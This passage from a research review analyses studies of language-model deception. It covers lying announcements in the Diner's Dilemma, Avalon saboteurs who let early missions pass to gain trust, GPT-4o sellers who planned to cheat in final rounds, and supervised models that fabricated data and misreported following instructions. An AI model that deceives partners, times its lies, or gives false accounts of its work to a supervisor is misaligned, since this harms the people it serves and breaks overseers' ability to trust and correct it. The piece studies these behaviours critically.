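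When Claude and GPT played the Diner's Dilemma together, neither exploited the other. Shi and colleagues report that both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and that by the fourth round both truthfully announced the expensive dish. Trust scores rose to about 4 although nobody's payoff changed, so the scores tracked whether a partner's announcements could be believed rather than whether the partner helped. The paper describes this as happening in a group of one Claude and four GPTs, but its appendix gives average rates of 44% and 66% for broken announcements in that group, which are too high if the players stopped breaking them after three rounds. The account better fits the reverse group, where one GPT broke 21% of its announcements and four Claudes broke 10%. In either case, whether GPT kept lying in this game depended on the other players, because it never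 stopped in all-GPT groups.

Whether a model's partners change may also matter. CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and co-authors, tests mechanisms meant to sustain cooperation between language models. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, repetition sustains cooperation less well when the other players vary. This would be expected if models cooperate because particular partners can reward or punish them later. But CoopEval measures whether players cooperate, not whether they do what they said they would, and in the Diner's Dilemma those two measures gave opposite results.

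### A reputation that lasts from game to game

The models in these games played with a fixed group for ten short rounds. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) let agents carry memories from one complete game to the next. Five copies of GPT-5.1, named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve, played Avalon 50 times. Two of the five players are secretly saboteurs, who win if three of the five missions fail or if they identify the player with the Merlin role. Each game reassigns the roles and reveals them at the end. Each agent then writes notes on its own play and on every other player, and receives some of these notes in later games.

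Ellawela found 105 remarks in which an agent cited earlier games to support a choice. To measure reputation, he counted words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes up to game 20. Alice and Diana had the most, and Bob and Eve the fewest. Over the remaining games, Alice and Diana together joined 150 approved missions, 46% more than the 103 Bob and Eve joined. The gap was still 38% after Ellawela excluded the times when leaders picked themselves.

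Such a reputation would help a saboteur, who has to get onto a mission to make it fail. But the result comes from comparing two pairs of players in a single series of games. All five players were the same model, so their reputations must have come from the roles they drew, chance events, or their names and places in the list. The agents also knew everyone's role when they wrote their notes. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was loyal and never after games in which he was a saboteur, which may reflect hindsight as much as his behavior.

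Since the roles are random, a player's loyalty in the last game is no evidence of which side it is on now. The agents sometimes recognised this, as when Bob warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". A cautious player would still want to remember how each partner behaves in each role, but not which role that partner had last time.

Ellawela also ran 60 games with memory and 60 without, with groups of five to ten players. The saboteurs won 40 of the games with memory and 48 of those without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that memory helped the saboteurs more than the players they were trying to deceive.

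### Saboteurs who wait

A saboteur can let an early mission succeed to gain the others' trust and then sabotage a later one. Human players call this being a sleeper agent. Ellawela tested whether this behavior depends on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model deliberates before it answers. Decisions took an average of 7.5 seconds at the low setting, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high.

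| Five-player games | Games in which saboteurs let early missions pass |
|---|---|
| Low effort | 0 of 6 |
| Medium effort | 5 of 6 |
| High effort | 4 of 6 |
| Low effort, in the other parts of the study | 27 of 76 |

The contrast between 0 of 6 and 9 of 12 exaggerates the effect, because the rate in the much larger low-effort sample was 36%. (That sample should contain only 70 games according to the study's list, so the 76 may include the six low-effort games in the first row.) A difference as large as that between 27 of 76 and 9 of 12 would arise by chance only about once in 75 comparisons if the games were independent. They weren't, because the agents remembered earlier games. If waiting worked once, the notes could have led the same group to wait again. High effort also produced no more waiting than medium effort.

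The prompts told saboteurs to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy, and to choose success or failure "strategically", but left the timing to the model. Waiting has an advantage in this version of the game because the first mission has only two members, so a loyal partner would immediately know who sabotaged it. A model that reasons for longer may work this out. It may also have learned the tactic from its training data, since people have written a great deal about how to play Avalon.

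The experiment suggests that deliberation changes when GPT-5.1 deceives. Ellawela doesn't report whether saboteurs who waited won more often, so the experiment doesn't show that the change is an improvement.

### Sellers who say they will cheat at the end

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a market much like the repeated seller's game. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all copies of GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality item costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. A seller who sells a low-quality item as high-quality makes $6 and the buyer loses $4, while an honest sale of a high-quality item makes the seller $4. Buyers rate each purchase, and everyone can see the totals.

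Sellers knew there would be ten rounds, so here a model could plan for the last one. Before the sellers acted, Lei and colleagues asked them about five known weaknesses of rating systems. Every seller intended to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating no longer matters. About 63% intended to escape a bad record by starting again under a new identity, and 43% intended to exploit the period before the first ratings appeared. Only 23% planned to build a good record on cheap items and then cheat on expensive ones.

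The sellers' behaviour was much less clear-cut than their stated plans. On average, they sold 45.8 falsely labelled items out of 357 in each run. The reported profits imply that about 216 of the rest were genuine high-quality items, so roughly one in six items labelled "high quality" was false. They made the most low-quality items in the first round, 48.2, and then between 10 and 13 a round. Lei and colleagues describe some loss of quality in late rounds, but these counts show no sign of the general defection that every seller's plan had included. The counts also include low-quality items with honest labels, so they don't show exactly when the sellers deceived buyers. Real sellers do seem to act on such plans. In an eBay study cited by Lei and colleagues, negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left.

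The GPT-4o sellers also gave up a lot of money. The buyers had more to spend than the sellers could produce, so every item sold regardless of its seller's ratings. A seller could have spent its $18 budget on nine false items and earned $54 in every round. Ten sellers doing this would have made $5,400 in a run, but the GPT-4o sellers made $1,234. Their restraint may have been reasonable given the warning in their prompt that buyers might not purchase everything.

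In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a claim. If the claim was false, the buyer could pay $1 to challenge it and collect the seller's deposit of $8. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Falsely labelled items | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
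| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that enforcement changed how the sellers reasoned. Their own analysis makes it more puzzling that the possibility of a warrant reduced cheating, because the most profitable way to cheat was still available. A seller could avoid the penalty by offering false items without a warrant, and since everything sold, those items would still have earned $6 each.

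When the researchers let sellers exchange messages and added news of rising fees, a price war or debts, false sales in the market without warrants fell to between 7.4 and 9.8 a run. Financial pressure should have made cheating more attractive. The messages between sellers may have had a different effect, and the experiment can't separate the two. But GPT-4o deceived much less often in response to features of the text that should not have reduced deception, and it barely exploited a payoff that should have raised its deception rate to 100%.

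### Long projects under a supervisor

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a job instead of a game. One model works through 14 linked consulting tasks, such as estimating a market and planning a product launch. A second model supervises, gives feedback after each attempt and keeps a running score of its trust in the first. Unexpected events, such as missing survey data or investors threatening to withdraw, add pressure. When the project ends, a third model reads the record and marks the deceptive steps.

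Each of the 11 models was tested on 20 projects. The share of deceptive steps ranged from 21.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. The most common type of deception was falsification, such as inventing data. The supervisor had less trust in models that the auditor marked as more deceptive. It may have noticed the deception, or poor work may have both lowered its trust and led the models to make false claims.

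Xu and colleagues argue that short tests miss deception that develops over a long interaction. GPT-4o's deception rate was 63.7% in their study and 29.3% on an earlier benchmark of single exchanges. But the two tests also differ in their tasks, pressures and scoring, so the comparison can't show that length caused the gap.

In a better comparison, using the same projects, an auditor who saw the whole record found 7.1% more deception than one who saw only the step after each event. At most 12.6% of those additional cases were omissions or misstatements that came several turns later. A short test would therefore miss some deception, but most of it was visible right after the event that prompted it.

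In their case studies, Xu and colleagues describe "chains of deception", in which a model departs slightly from its instructions and, if nobody corrects it, goes on to fabricate information. The supervisor told Gemini 2.5 Pro several times to give the round number when it cited documents, but the model kept leaving the number out while claiming to have internalised the requirement. The model's earlier claims were in its context, and repeating or defending them is an easy way to continue the text. A chain can therefore grow without any plan to deceive at a particular time. It is also often unclear from the record whether the model misrepresented what it knew or made a mistake.

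In this setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1 both deceived more often as pressure increased from low to high, as expected. At the highest level, GPT-4o deceived less often, and Xu and colleagues found that it tended to respond to these events with statements about honesty and reliability. A description of an emergency may resemble situations in which GPT-4o was trained to be careful.

### Learned timing or a habit triggered by the prompt?

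Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and 6% in the second. It may have learned that false announcements earned nothing. But its second-round prompt also included, for the first time, a reference to previous interactions and ratings of the other players based on whether they kept their word. These additions could make a model more honest whatever happened in the first round. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such drops could reflect prompt-sensitive rules of thumb instead of strategic learning.

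A language model with fixed weights could still adapt to its opponent, since a fixed rule such as ERM does. The issue is whether the model's decision to deceive depends on the parts of the record that determine what deception will earn. An experimenter can test this by editing one of those parts, leaving the rest of the record unchanged, and checking whether the decision changes.

| Change to what the model reads | A model that times its lies by their value | A habit triggered by the wording |
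|---|---|---|
| The same history, but earlier lies succeeded instead of failing | lies more often | no change |
| The same history, but the partner is new and knows nothing of it | lies as if it had a clean record | continues as before |
| The same payoffs, with unfamiliar names for the game and its actions | no change | may change a lot |
| The most valuable round comes fourth instead of last | saves its lie for the fourth round | lies at the end or at its usual rate |

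The last of these changes is useful because language models are trained on text about repeated games, so a model that defects in a final round may be reproducing the textbook strategy. Ettinger and Jehiel's game, in which the fifth of 20 periods counted most, would be a harder test, particularly if the experimenter changed the most important period from game to game. With a scripted partner, the experimenter would know the value of each lie and could compare the model's earnings with those of a player who lies equally often but at random times. This would show whether the model's timing increased its earnings.

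The GPTs in the Diner's Dilemma kept lying when nobody believed them and they gained nothing, which is consistent with habit. GPT-4o's sellers changed their behaviour when warrants became available, although the best way to cheat still worked. Claude's play in El Farol looks more like a response to the other players, since it went to the bar much more profitably with the Llamas than with its own copies. But Claude was exploiting announcements it had learned or assumed to be false, rather than choosing when to deceive.

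Adaptation in context also differs from training in how long it lasts. Training changes the model's weights, so a policy learned that way carries over into every later conversation, while anything the model learned only from its context is lost when that context is removed. An experimenter can therefore delete Bob's notes on the earlier games of Avalon, or replace them with Alice's, and see whether he still waits before he sabotages a mission.
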